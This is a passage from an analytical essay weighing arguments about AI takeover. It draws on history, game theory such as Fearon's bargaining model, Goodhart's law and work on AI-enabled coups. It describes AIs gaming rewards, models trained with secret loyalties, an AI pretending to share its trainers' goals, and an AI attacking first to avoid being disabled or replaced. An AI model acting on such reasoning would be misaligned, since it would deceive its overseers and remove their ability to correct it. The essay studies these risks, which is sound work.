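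People also respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they take out their money and it fails, however sound it was. Likewise, the belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could produce strikes, new laws or a new political movement before AI takes many jobs. Jedlička calls such a sudden break a "social singularity" and doesn't assume that it would be peaceful or that the right side would win.

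The objection seriously weakens gradual disempowerment as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but their answer, that each part of society puts pressure on the others, explains only why resistance would be hard, not why it would fail. The objection is less effective against the mechanism they describe. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a crowd can frighten a government because soldiers may refuse to shoot. If AI removes the need for workers and soldiers, the kinds of opposition Jedlička has in mind grow weaker as the danger grows. People would have to use their power while they still had it, but early on the harm might look too small to fight over.

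### Corporations and governments

Grace tests the argument about AI by putting corporations in the place of the AI. A large corporation pursues goals, but nobody knows how to give it exactly the goals that humanity would choose, and profit is a poor substitute. It can think about more things at once than any individual can, and it seeks money and influence. If the argument were sound as it stands, corporations should have taken control of the future or destroyed everyone by now. They do cause some serious problems, but people and other organisations mostly keep these under control, and many people are glad that corporations exist.

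One can reply that corporations are made of people, who won't do just anything for their employer, or that they aren't clever or single-minded enough to be a threat. Grace expects these replies and says that the argument about AI must then include such differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. Her demand is fair, and it counts against the claim that any powerful agent with the wrong goals is deadly, but less against the claim that danger arises when restraints are weak. Kulveit and colleagues would add that human staff are one of the restraints, and that companies are now trying to replace them.

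Corporations may also be the wrong comparison, because governments are the most powerful organisations that people have built. A government stops any company that starts to look like a rival, and no state would let a company keep nuclear missiles. Companies may therefore behave well mainly because governments are watching them.

The East India Company was run by ordinary human beings, but where it had power over weaker people, it behaved much as the pessimists would expect of an AI. It was a trading company with shareholders in London, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men and ruled much of India. When famine struck Bengal in 1770, it kept collecting the land tax from a starving population. Parliament gradually brought it under control and took over its Indian territories in 1858, after a great rebellion.

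Some governments have brought disaster on millions of people, and several have built enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity and have come close to using them by mistake. But no government has ruled the whole world or lasted forever. Other states have resisted it, and its officials have grown old and died. A superintelligence might face neither limit. The comparison with governments is therefore more worrying than the one with corporations, though no government has been an example of what people fear most.

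### When the strong have held back

Powerful groups sometimes stop harming weaker ones even when the harm is profitable, as Britain did when it abolished slavery. In the late eighteenth century, British ships carried more captives across the Atlantic than those of any other country. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the colonies. Most of the people who signed petitions for abolition lived thousands of miles from the plantations and had nothing to fear from the slaves.

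The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery when it no longer served British economic interests. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable, and the colonies' economy still growing, when Parliament banned the trade. Britain's later campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is also hard to explain by self-interest, since Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that it cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it.

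The slaves weren't powerless either. In what is now Haiti, they rose in 1791 and over the next twelve years defeated French, Spanish and British forces. In Jamaica, tens of thousands joined a revolt at Christmas in 1831, and Parliament passed the abolition law less than two years later, so fear probably influenced the timing. Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the slaves, most of whom had to keep working unpaid for their old masters for several more years.

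The extension of the vote followed a similar pattern. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that the elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote largely to avoid revolution, as one would expect if rulers respond to threats. Votes for women fit this less well. New Zealand's all-male parliament gave women the vote in 1893 after they petitioned for it, though nobody expected them to revolt. Most members had wives or daughters, and family ties may have influenced their decision.

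In all of these cases, the strong group was divided. Some members had no stake in the harm, or cared about the people who suffered it, and they could argue with the rest and outvote them. An alliance of AI systems might not be divided this way, particularly if they were copies of one model. But if their training had given them some concern for people, there might be no need for some of them to oppose the rest.

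Animals are the closest thing to Hume's imaginary creatures, since they can't petition, revolt or vote. Yet in 1822 Parliament made it a crime to beat horses, cattle and sheep cruelly, and many countries now have much wider laws. The concern behind these laws must have come from people, which is good evidence that compassion alone can restrain the strong.

But people also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly chickens, and many of these spend their lives in crowded sheds. Hardly anyone who eats them wishes them harm. They want a cheap dinner, and they don't see the sheds. Laws against cruelty often exempt common farming practices that would be crimes if done to a dog. People's concern for animals is sincere, but they often don't act on it when that would mean giving up something they enjoy every day.

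Humanity has treated weaker species better when it had little to lose. The countries in the International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, by which time whales were scarce and other oils had replaced theirs in lamps, soap and margarine. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic have since recovered from a few hundred to about 25,000. The agreement showed real restraint, but it followed a century in which whale oil was very valuable and almost nobody limited their hunting.

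Humans have helped some of the gorillas in Russell's comparison. There are now a little over 1,000 mountain gorillas, more than in the 1980s, because guards protect them from poachers and vets treat their injuries. Some of the people who pay for this do so because they like gorillas, while others earn a living from gorilla tourism. Rwanda charges foreign tourists $1,500 for an hour with a gorilla family.

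## Whether agents with different values must endanger one another

The last premise is that only shared values would stop a powerful agent from harming people. It raises the questions of how closely an AI's values would have to match human ones, and whether something else, such as law or trade, could prevent the harm instead.

### How close the match must be

Yudkowsky thinks the match with human values must be very close. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future without detailed values inherited from humans "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who traded goods we can't imagine and whose lives made no sense to us. But he thinks even this future would depend on some human values, such as a wish for new experiences, and would be dull without them.

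Yudkowsky uses the endless repetition of one "best" day to illustrate what could happen if a single value were missing. In his second example, a mind values the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they have any basis, so it feels forever that it has just made a great discovery or found the perfect lover, without doing either. In his third, a mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though he isn't sure that this is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the future worthless, but not that this is true of every value.

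Yudkowsky thinks that most superintelligences wouldn't get bored as humans do. Nearly any agent has reason to try things out, but only until it knows enough. A visitor who spends a month in a strange town, for example, may try a dozen restaurants and then eat at the best one every night. In his view, evolution happened to give humans a desire for novelty for its own sake.

Grace objects that these examples all remove a whole value, and training doesn't tend to produce that kind of mistake. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Similarly, a person listing human values might forget boredom, while an AI that learned from examples would be more likely to get many values slightly wrong, for instance by valuing satisfaction a little more than joy. Grace can't think of a slight error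 that would be a disaster.

But a powerful agent might search for the best possible world by its own standard, whereas a program that produces typical faces doesn't search for the most face-like picture possible. In 2015 Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that an image-recognition program would label with near certainty. Some of the results looked like television static to people, but the program labelled them as robins or cheetahs with more than 99 per cent confidence. It recognised photographs of robins very well but badly mislabelled pictures unlike those it had learned from.

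This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an AI that had learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. It earned reward for hitting targets along the course. A boat that hits many targets usually gets round the course too, but the AI circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again without finishing.

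#### A numerical test

How much a slight error in values matters depends on what kind of error it is. Suppose an agent chooses one of a million options. We score each option by how good it is for people, in standard deviations from the average, so an average option scores 0 and most score between −2 and 2. The agent has its own scores, which have a correlation of 0.9 with ours. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights, then on average:

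value to us = 0.9 × the agent's score

The best of a million options scores about 4.9 on the agent's measure, so it is worth about 4.4 on ours. We would have got about 4.9 by choosing for ourselves, so we lose only a tenth of the possible gain. We also gain when the agent searches more options, since the best of a billion scores about 6.1 on its measure and 5.5 on ours.

Suppose a second agent agrees with us exactly about all but one of a million options, and overrates that one by 480 standard deviations. This single error is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.9, the same as the first agent's. The second agent will choose the overrated option whatever its real value. If the error is unrelated to that value, the expected value of the choice is 0, the same as if we chose at random. The first agent gives us nearly everything we want, even though its correlation with our values is no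 higher.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They write the agent's score as U = V + X, where V is the real value and X is an error independent of V. They then ask what the average V is among options whose U is above some threshold. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Errors have light tails if huge ones almost never occur, as with heights, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, and heavy tails if huge ones occasionally occur, as with fortunes.

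| Errors (X) | Average real value (V) as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| Light tails | Rises without limit, if V has no upper limit |
| Heavy tails, and much heavier than those of V | Falls back to that of a random option |

With heavy tails, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from great value.

Developers who train language models on human ratings usually penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, partly to limit the damage from faulty scores. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not work if the errors in the scores have heavy tails. For example, if the scoring system overrates some odd answer by a million points, a model can raise its average score 10 points by giving that answer once in 100,000 replies. Its behaviour hardly changes, so the penalty is small.

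Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source scoring models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. That is reassuring about those models, though later ones could differ. Capping the reward would also prevent the problem. The threshold results assume that errors are independent of real value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably untrue in practice.

"Catastrophic" in their title means only that the agent's choice is no better than a random one. How bad that is depends on the agent's options. A random reply from a chatbot is useless, but a random arrangement of all matter on Earth would have no people in it. The fragility of value is therefore a serious worry if an agent can choose from almost everything physically possible, but a much smaller one if it can choose only from what others will let it do.

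#### A region of acceptable values

Human values also cover a range, so an AI would not have to match one exact set of them. Grace observes that people's values would probably still differ after long reflection. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, you could expect a future under its control to be no worse for you than one controlled by some other human. Grace allows that this could still be much worse than a future shaped by your own values.

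Incentives can keep agents from doing harm across a larger range of values. Most of the time, even very nasty people do nothing terrible, because it isn't in their interest. Grace expects this range to be smaller for more capable agents, but not to vanish. An argument that AI is dangerous therefore has to show that training would give it values outside this range, not just slightly wrong ones, and nobody knows where the range ends. Grace makes an exception for an AI that understands what its trainers want and only pretends to want it too, because its real values could be anything.

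### Whether people would pass the same test

Comparing a future controlled by AI with one controlled by another human is less comforting if other humans are dangerous too. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why the argument that value is fragile should apply only to AI. Several of his friends would be content to repeat a perfect experience forever, or to live in a machine that gave them wonderful illusions. According to Yudkowsky, either would destroy nearly everything of value.

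People who agree about everyday life can want very different things in extreme cases. Two moral philosophers may give to the same charities, though one wants as much happiness as possible and the other only wants as little suffering as possible. If each could redesign the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second might leave it empty. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one you take, but then they split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs.

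Other reasons for expecting AIs to go wrong also apply to people. Soares predicts that the first artificial minds will have a tangle of conflicting impulses, and that their eventual goals will depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this is a fair description of human beings. Many people also care mostly about themselves and their families, so their goals conflict with other people's even without any philosophical reflection.

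Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that you could trust nobody else, or even yourself next year, because you might read a book or fall in love and your values would change slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But the reasoning requires an agent to be safe with complete power over everything, forever, and human society has never relied on people who could meet that standard. People share some moral norms, but they also limit one another's power, so they seldom find out what others would do with absolute power. Carlsmith concludes that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power.

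A large number of AIs could still endanger humans even if they balanced one another. Carlsmith imagines a world in which some AIs want only staples and others only thumb-tacks. They might fight, or they might trade and keep their treaties, but humans may be too weak to be included in any agreement, since they have nothing to sell and can't defend themselves. He thinks that agents who care about people need enough power to protect what they care about, though they don't need to rule the world.

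### More people, more strangers

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, accepts that people would probably suffer if every powerful agent were completely indifferent to them. But he rejects a stronger claim he suspects lies behind this one, that every additional powerful agent with different values makes things worse for you. If humans differ as much as Carlsmith suggests, every birth adds such an agent, so the stronger claim would imply that ordinary population growth is bad for everyone already alive.

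Barnett doubts that, even from a selfish point of view, he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, though his share of the world's power would be ten times as large. A bigger population has more bakers, doctors and inventors. He sees no reason for this to change if there were 80 billion agents of human ability and nine in ten of them were AIs. He also doubts that he would lose out if 8 billion people lived beside 8 billion AIs that were on average nine times as powerful as a human. He adds that living with AIs could end badly if they were warlike, stayed outside human culture or naturally formed an alliance against people.

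This is a good argument that different values are not dangerous by themselves. How far it applies to AI depends on why population growth has been mostly harmless. One reason is that it is gradual. Even at its fastest, in the 1960s, the world's population grew by only about 2 per cent a year, and each new person spent many years small and dependent, learning the language and customs of the people already there. By contrast, a company can start thousands of copies of an AI in a day.

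New people also grow up to be about as strong as everyone else. In Barnett's last example, the AIs together would have nine-tenths of all power. That might not matter if they disagreed among themselves as much as people do. But if they were copies of a few models, they could easily form the alliance he warns about.

Finally, people need one another. A selfish baker still has to please customers, and will need a doctor one day. Most people also refrain from theft and fraud even when they could probably get away with it, so others spend less on security and lawyers.

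Where these conditions did not hold, population growth was a disaster for the people already there. The population of the United States grew from about 5 million in 1800 to 76 million in 1900. Few Native Americans gained from this, because the newcomers were stronger and wanted their land more than their goods or labor.

### Why enemies usually have a deal to make

Even agents with opposing goals have a reason not to fight, because fighting wastes things they both want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that this makes war between rational states a puzzle. The two sides could have avoided the losses of war by agreeing beforehand on a similar outcome, so a good explanation has to show why they didn't. Many scholars had explained war by saying that no world government exists to prevent it, or that each side expects to gain more than it loses, but Fearon argues that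 neither explanation shows this.

He imagines two states with $100 to divide. Either can go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each, an expected $50 in winnings minus the $20 cost. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30, such as $31 and $69, or $50 and $50.

More generally, let w be the chance that state A would win, and let a and b be what the war would cost A and B, as fractions of what is at stake. Both states prefer peace if A's share, x, is in this range:

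w − a < x < w + b

Because a and b are always more than zero, some division always suits both states. This assumes that the states don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide whatever they are arguing about, though money can often make up for something indivisible. They don't need to share values or wish each other well.

Fearon thinks rational states fail to find such a deal for two main reasons. One is that each state has hidden information about its own forces. If both feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can simply believe the other.

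The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to what it will do later. To extend Fearon's example with invented numbers, suppose states A and B have $100 to divide every year for ten years. A war costs each side $20 once, and the winner takes everything from then on. This year each state has an even chance of winning a war, but from next year A would win nine times out of ten.

If B fights now, it can expect $480. An equal split every year would give each side $500, which both prefer to fighting. But next year A will be able to demand almost everything, because fighting then would be worth only $70 to B. Even if A gave B the whole $100 this year, B could count on only $170 in total. So B attacks at once. A would promise to keep sharing equally, but nobody could make A keep its promise after it became strong.

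Both problems seem likely between people and advanced AI. Developers can't reliably tell what their models want, and they have reasons to hide some of their safeguards from the models. The balance of power could also change much faster than it does between countries. People who see an AI growing stronger have a reason to disable it early, and an AI that expects this has a reason to act first. An individual model might also see itself as the declining side, since its developer will soon replace it with a better one. AIs could have an advantage over states if they could show others their goals and prove that they wouldn't change them, as the AI that won Alice's trust did. But nobody can yet read a language model's goals well enough for that.

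Even if two sides reach a deal, it may not be fair. Suppose A is certain to win a war over $100, and fighting would cost it only $1. A won't accept less than $99, so B can get at most $1 from peace. What a weak party can demand depends on how much it could hurt the strong one, as Hobbes and Hume would have expected. A superintelligence that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing would need to offer it very little.

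### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should worry less about what future machines will want and more about whether they will obey the law. If you had to move to another country, he says, you would look for a place where your skills were useful, good things were cheap, and nobody was likely to rob or kill you. You probably wouldn't choose by studying surveys of what its people value.

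Hanson would choose machines in the same way. As long as they aren't vastly more capable than people, he would want them to be productive, law-abiding trading partners. Once the machines are far ahead, humans would be like pensioners who have retired abroad. They would have savings but no useful skills, and would mainly need the locals to respect their property. He thinks humans could live comfortably if the machines kept the peace with them using the same laws that the machines used among themselves.

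#### The game with and without trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider what laws would be needed. They discuss AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are at least moderately powerful. Under present law, an AI can't own anything, and people may switch it off or retrain it whenever they like. Humanity and the AI each choose either to ignore the other or to attack it, which means destroying it or permanently removing its power. The numbers in this table are invented, but the game has the structure that Salib and Goldstein describe.

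| | AI ignores humanity | AI attacks humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity ignores AI** | Humanity 3, AI 3 | Humanity 0, AI 5 |
| **Humanity attacks AI** | Humanity 5, AI 0 | Humanity 1, AI 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game the American students played. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, though each would get 3 if neither attacked.

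People could promise to leave the AI alone, but *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument, says this probably wouldn't work because the AI would expect them to break the promise as soon as keeping it hurt their interests. Even a small change in the balance of power could also bring back the conflict.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, much as companies can. They think political rights, such as the vote, are probably unnecessary. The first three rights would let people and AIs trade, and an attack would end the trade. Suppose trade earns each side 1 point a year. After ten years, peace is worth 13 points to each of them, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5. Attacking remains the better choice if the other side is going to attack, so each needs some trust in the other. With these numbers, keeping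 the peace is the better bet if there is more than a one in nine chance that the other side will do the same.

Owning property would also give an AI something to lose, because courts could then fine it for fraud or violence. Salib and Goldstein consider the danger that AIs would use their new wealth to gain power, but argue that the incentives for peace outweigh it.

*From Conflict to Coexistence* objects that a game between one united humanity and one AI, each with only two moves, is too simple. In reality, one company might honour its contracts with AIs while another breaks them. People might also disagree about whether an AI should have any rights.

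#### What people would have to sell

An AI that was better than people at everything might still trade with them, because doing small jobs itself would leave it less time for more valuable ones. Suppose it earns £1,000 an hour by designing medicines and could do a shop's accounts in six minutes. Doing the accounts itself would cost it £100 in lost earnings. If a bookkeeper would do them for £20, both gain at any price between £20 and £100.

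But this works only if the AI's time is scarce. If running another copy for six minutes costs a penny, the AI won't pay the bookkeeper more than that. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, and only about 3 million by 1960. The animals could still pull ploughs as well as before, but once tractors were available, their work was no longer worth the cost of their food.

Hanson's pensioners can live without working only if the law protects their savings. The powerful can keep their promises to one another and still leave outsiders unprotected. In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming land in Africa, and didn't invite any African rulers. Superintelligent machines could likewise respect each other's property without respecting ours. We would be safer if their laws made it hard to take human property without making their own less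 secure, but they might be clever enough to write laws that protected only machines.

The history of the Great Lakes region shows how much law and trade can do and when they stop working. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how French colonists and Algonquian peoples lived together there from the middle of the seventeenth century. They had very different ideas about marriage, property and murder. But neither could force the other to obey, and they needed each other for trade and as allies in war, so they developed customs both could accept, such as ways to settle matters after a killing. By 1815 the United States had become strong enough to do without Native American allies in the region, and this way of life collapsed. The two peoples' values had differed from the beginning, so that difference alone can't explain why the arrangement ended when it did.

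Salib and Goldstein's proposal is therefore more convincing for moderately powerful AIs than for a superintelligence like the one in the earlier takeover calculation, which is almost certain to win and doesn't mind harming people.

### Outnumbering a hostile superintelligence

If a superintelligence won't keep the peace willingly, other superintelligences might be able to force it to. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His example is the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, whose values he considers about as misaligned as any person's have ever been. North Korea has more than 50 nuclear bombs, and with its present weapons it might have ruled the world 200 years ago. Today it is one of the poorest countries, because other countries are much stronger. Barak concludes that the harm an agent can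 do depends on its power relative to others.

Barak expects many companies and governments to have superintelligent AI. Some of its computing power would go to attacks, some to defence, and the rest to ordinary business. Societies already keep order by spending much more on police and other defences than criminals and terrorists spend on attacks. More intelligence would help both sides, so Barak thinks that order could continue if the defenders stayed well ahead. He also thinks the difficulty of an attack grows faster than its size, so killing a thousand people in one attack is harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

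A commenter on Barak's essay replied that superintelligent AI might produce a century's worth of new technology in five years, including many new ways to kill everyone. Defenders would have to counter each one in time. If they had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of ten threats, and the chances were independent, they would have only about a 60 per cent chance of stopping all ten. Some threats may also be far easier to create than to stop. Another commenter pointed out that AIs could be much more alike than people are, so if one was misaligned, the others might be misaligned for the same reason.

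Barak answered that he isn't promising safety. He thinks the defenders would need an overwhelming advantage, like the one the United States has over North Korea but not over Russia. The American advantage keeps Kim's neighbours fairly safe from him, but it doesn't protect the roughly 26 million people he rules.

Barak's defenders wouldn't have to share all of humanity's values. He wants AIs to follow detailed rules written by people, as a judge follows a clear law, and to use ordinary human judgement only where the rules are ambiguous or incomplete. He hopes they would have the basic empathy that most people have, but he doesn't want them to break a rule because they think they know better. This might be easier than giving an AI a perfect copy of human values, but Barak says nobody yet knows how to make AI follow rules reliably enough. His plan needs AIs that do, because the strongest AIs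 have to be on the defenders' side.

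## Whether powerful AI would be safe if it served human aims

If somebody solved Barak's problem, AIs would reliably do what people told them. *The real AI nightmare* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) argues that people should fear such AIs more than disobedient ones, because "the real danger is us". Everyone who has run a government had human values, yet governments have killed vast numbers of people.

### What people have done with power

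The political scientist Rudolph Rummel tried to count these deaths. He included people whom governments shot, starved or worked to death, but not soldiers who died in battle. In *Death by Government* (1994), he put the total from 1900 to 1987 at 169 million. He later raised it to 262 million for the whole century, mostly by adding deaths in European colonies and in the famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward.

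Other scholars doubt these figures. Tomislav Dulić argued in 2004 that Rummel had relied on poor sources for Yugoslavia and so greatly overestimated the deaths there. Benjamin Valentino, who defined mass killing differently in *Final Solutions* (2004), estimated between 60 and 150 million deaths. Scholars disagree partly about whether a famine counts as killing when a government causes it by bad policy and then lets it continue. But even if the lowest of these estimates is right, human values do not make power safe.

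The killers were often ordinary people. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows a German police battalion of about 500, many of them middle-aged family men from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander ordered them to shoot Jews in the Polish town of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel able to do it. About a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. Alan Fiske and Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence feels morally right to the people who commit it. If so, human values sometimes motivate people to kill.

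People have also risked killing on this scale by mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. According to Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, if he had reported an attack, the Soviet Union would very likely have retaliated in full. That is uncertain, since Russian officials later said their forces would never have retaliated on the evidence of one system. But Petrov's superiors would have had only minutes to look for more evidence.

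### What limited the worst rulers

Some of the worst rulers did great harm until they died. Within about a month of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors dropped a case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors and ordered the release of more than a million prisoners. Many of these successors had served Stalin for decades and helped run his terror.

Foreign rivals stopped other regimes. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed perhaps 1.5 to 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people in less than four years, and might have killed many more if Vietnam had not invaded and driven them from power in January 1979.

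Rulers also need other people to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's factories and bridges, and many officials and officers obstructed him. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow told the Alpha Group, a special forces unit, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and other opponents were sheltering. Forethought recounts that the commanders refused and the coup collapsed.

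Refusal is the least reliable of these limits, judging by the men at Józefów. Still, the killers' reluctance worried their superiors. The SS turned from shooting to gas partly because of the strain on the men who did the shooting, and the new technology made the killing depend less on how much the men could bear.

The more people a coup needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose a coup fails if any one of 100 officers refuses, and each officer has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is about 0.6 per cent. If the coup needs only ten officers, the chance is about 60 per cent. Real officers watch what the others do, and a coup can survive a few refusals, so these numbers are only illustrative.

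### How AI could remove the limits

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could let a very small group seize a country without anyone else's cooperation. They describe three ways this could become possible.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that were loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could instead give its models a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally until it was time to act. If these models helped build later ones, they could pass the loyalty on, and armies and ministries might install the models without knowing about it. Finally, a few people in a company or government could use the most capable AI to plan a coup, break into computer systems and design weapons before anyone else had anything comparable.

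Amodei similarly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button". A handful of people might command an army of AI-controlled drones without anyone else's cooperation. AI could also read everyone's messages and list those who disagreed with the government, including people who had never openly said so.

Amodei also expects that an AI companion that had known someone for years could persuade them to adopt almost any ideology. The evidence for that is much weaker, because the covert chatbot had almost no effect on Americans' views over eight weeks.

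Rival countries might not offer much protection either. Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would deter a country with a large lead in AI, because that country's AI might learn to find submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. A country could also fall to propaganda and surveillance without a nuclear response making sense at any point. He accepts that all of this may be infeasible. But even if several countries had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each government could still use its AI against its own people, who would have no comparable means of defending themselves.

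AI could also make a ruler's death matter less. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals and enforce it for an extremely long time. Stalin's successors could change course when he died, but AI systems built to carry out his wishes would have had no reason to.

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own, Anthropic. He wants to keep advanced chips from China and strictly limit what democracies may do with AI at home. He also wants to supply AI to democratic countries' armed forces, and he has a commercial interest in this because Anthropic sells AI to American defence and intelligence agencies.

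No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the case for expecting one rests on what future systems could do. It depends on armies replacing a great many people with AI without adding safeguards, although parliaments and generals would have years to notice the problem. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that outsiders check models for secret loyalties. If every military AI refused illegal orders, a coup would be harder than it is with human soldiers. But copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so a flaw in their training could make them all comply.

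### Whether power corrupts

The danger of an obedient AI depends on who gives the orders and how power affects that person. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues made some participants leaders, who decided how much money they and their followers received. Leaders could take more for themselves, but this reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to do this when they had more followers and when they had more options.

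A second experiment with 240 people followed leaders over time. Those who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The most corrupt leaders had both a lot of power and high testosterone. The participants were playing for modest sums with no police or voters to worry about, and extra options gave leaders more opportunities for corruption. Part of the effect may therefore have come from temptation rather than a change in the leaders' character.

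Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found a more mixed effect in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 students. In both, they measured moral identity, which is how important it is to a person to have moral qualities such as being fair and caring. In the experiment, some students wrote about a time when they had felt powerful and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a pool they shared with others.

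Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. So feeling powerful seemed to make people act more in line with the moral identity they already had. But remembering a time you felt powerful is very different from having power. Bendahan's leaders controlled other people's pay, so his less hopeful result is the better guide.

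The kind of person who wants to be a dictator may matter more than how power changes them. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people who combine the dark triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) with sadism are more likely to seek power and do unusual harm with it. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They suggest developing tests of character that people can't fake, and using them to keep such people out of the most powerful positions.

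Biographies of three dictators can't show how often such people come to power. Karen Landay and colleagues pooled studies of psychopathy and leadership in 2019 and found that people with more psychopathic traits were only very slightly more likely to become leaders. But most of the leaders studied were in ordinary workplaces, and seizing a country probably attracts a different sort of person. AI might also change which traits help someone seize power, though it might not favour kinder people. Someone who didn't need to win over generals could manage with less charm and more technical knowledge.

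### Human takeover and AI takeover

If people with power can be this dangerous, a takeover by a person using AI could be worse than a takeover by AI itself. Davidson leans towards this view in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note he shared to invite criticism.

Davidson begins with kindness. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does, whereas developers reward AI models for being helpful and honest. Developers can also watch a model's behaviour far more closely than a parent can watch a child's. Davidson thinks these differences are why today's models are nicer than most people.

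He expects that more training will take place in automated environments that reward finishing a task. An AI might then learn to dislike anything the task didn't strictly require, and a world run on that principle could contain little that people value. The late version of o3 focused heavily on its grader, which suggests that he is right to worry.

#### The kind of agent that seizes power

Comparing the average AI with the average human is a mistake, because perhaps neither would ever try to seize power. Davidson points out that people know roughly how much human values vary but know far less about the values of future AIs.

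Some invented numbers illustrate why this matters. Suppose we score the values of humans and AIs, with higher scores for better values. Human scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores have a higher average of 1, but a standard deviation of 3. Both sets of scores are normally distributed, and anyone who scores below −2 will seize power if they can.

| | Average score | Share who would seize power | Average score of those who would |
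|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 2% | −2.4 |
| AIs | 1 | 16% | −3.6 |

The average AI is kinder than the average human, but the average AI that seizes power is worse than the average human who does.

Davidson then casts doubt on this picture by arguing that an agent with good aims might also seize power to achieve them. He thinks agents refrain from seizing power mainly because they respect the law and other people's freedom. A takeover by an AI would show that its developers had failed to give it this respect, but they might still have made it care about people. A human who took over would also have ignored everyone else's consent, and Davidson expects that person to be unusually self-obsessed.

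A commenter on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thinks such a partial success is very unlikely. The commenter argues that making an AI care about humans for their own sake would be so difficult that developers who managed it would probably also have prevented the takeover. This is one of the main points the comparison depends on, and nobody has tested it on an AI that could take over.

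#### Cruelty and extinction

Davidson thinks a human ruler is much more likely to be cruel than an AI, since people enjoy revenge and some enjoy causing pain. An AI with very strange values would have no reason to torture anyone. Training can produce spiteful models, as happened with one trained to write insecure code, but developers try to avoid this.

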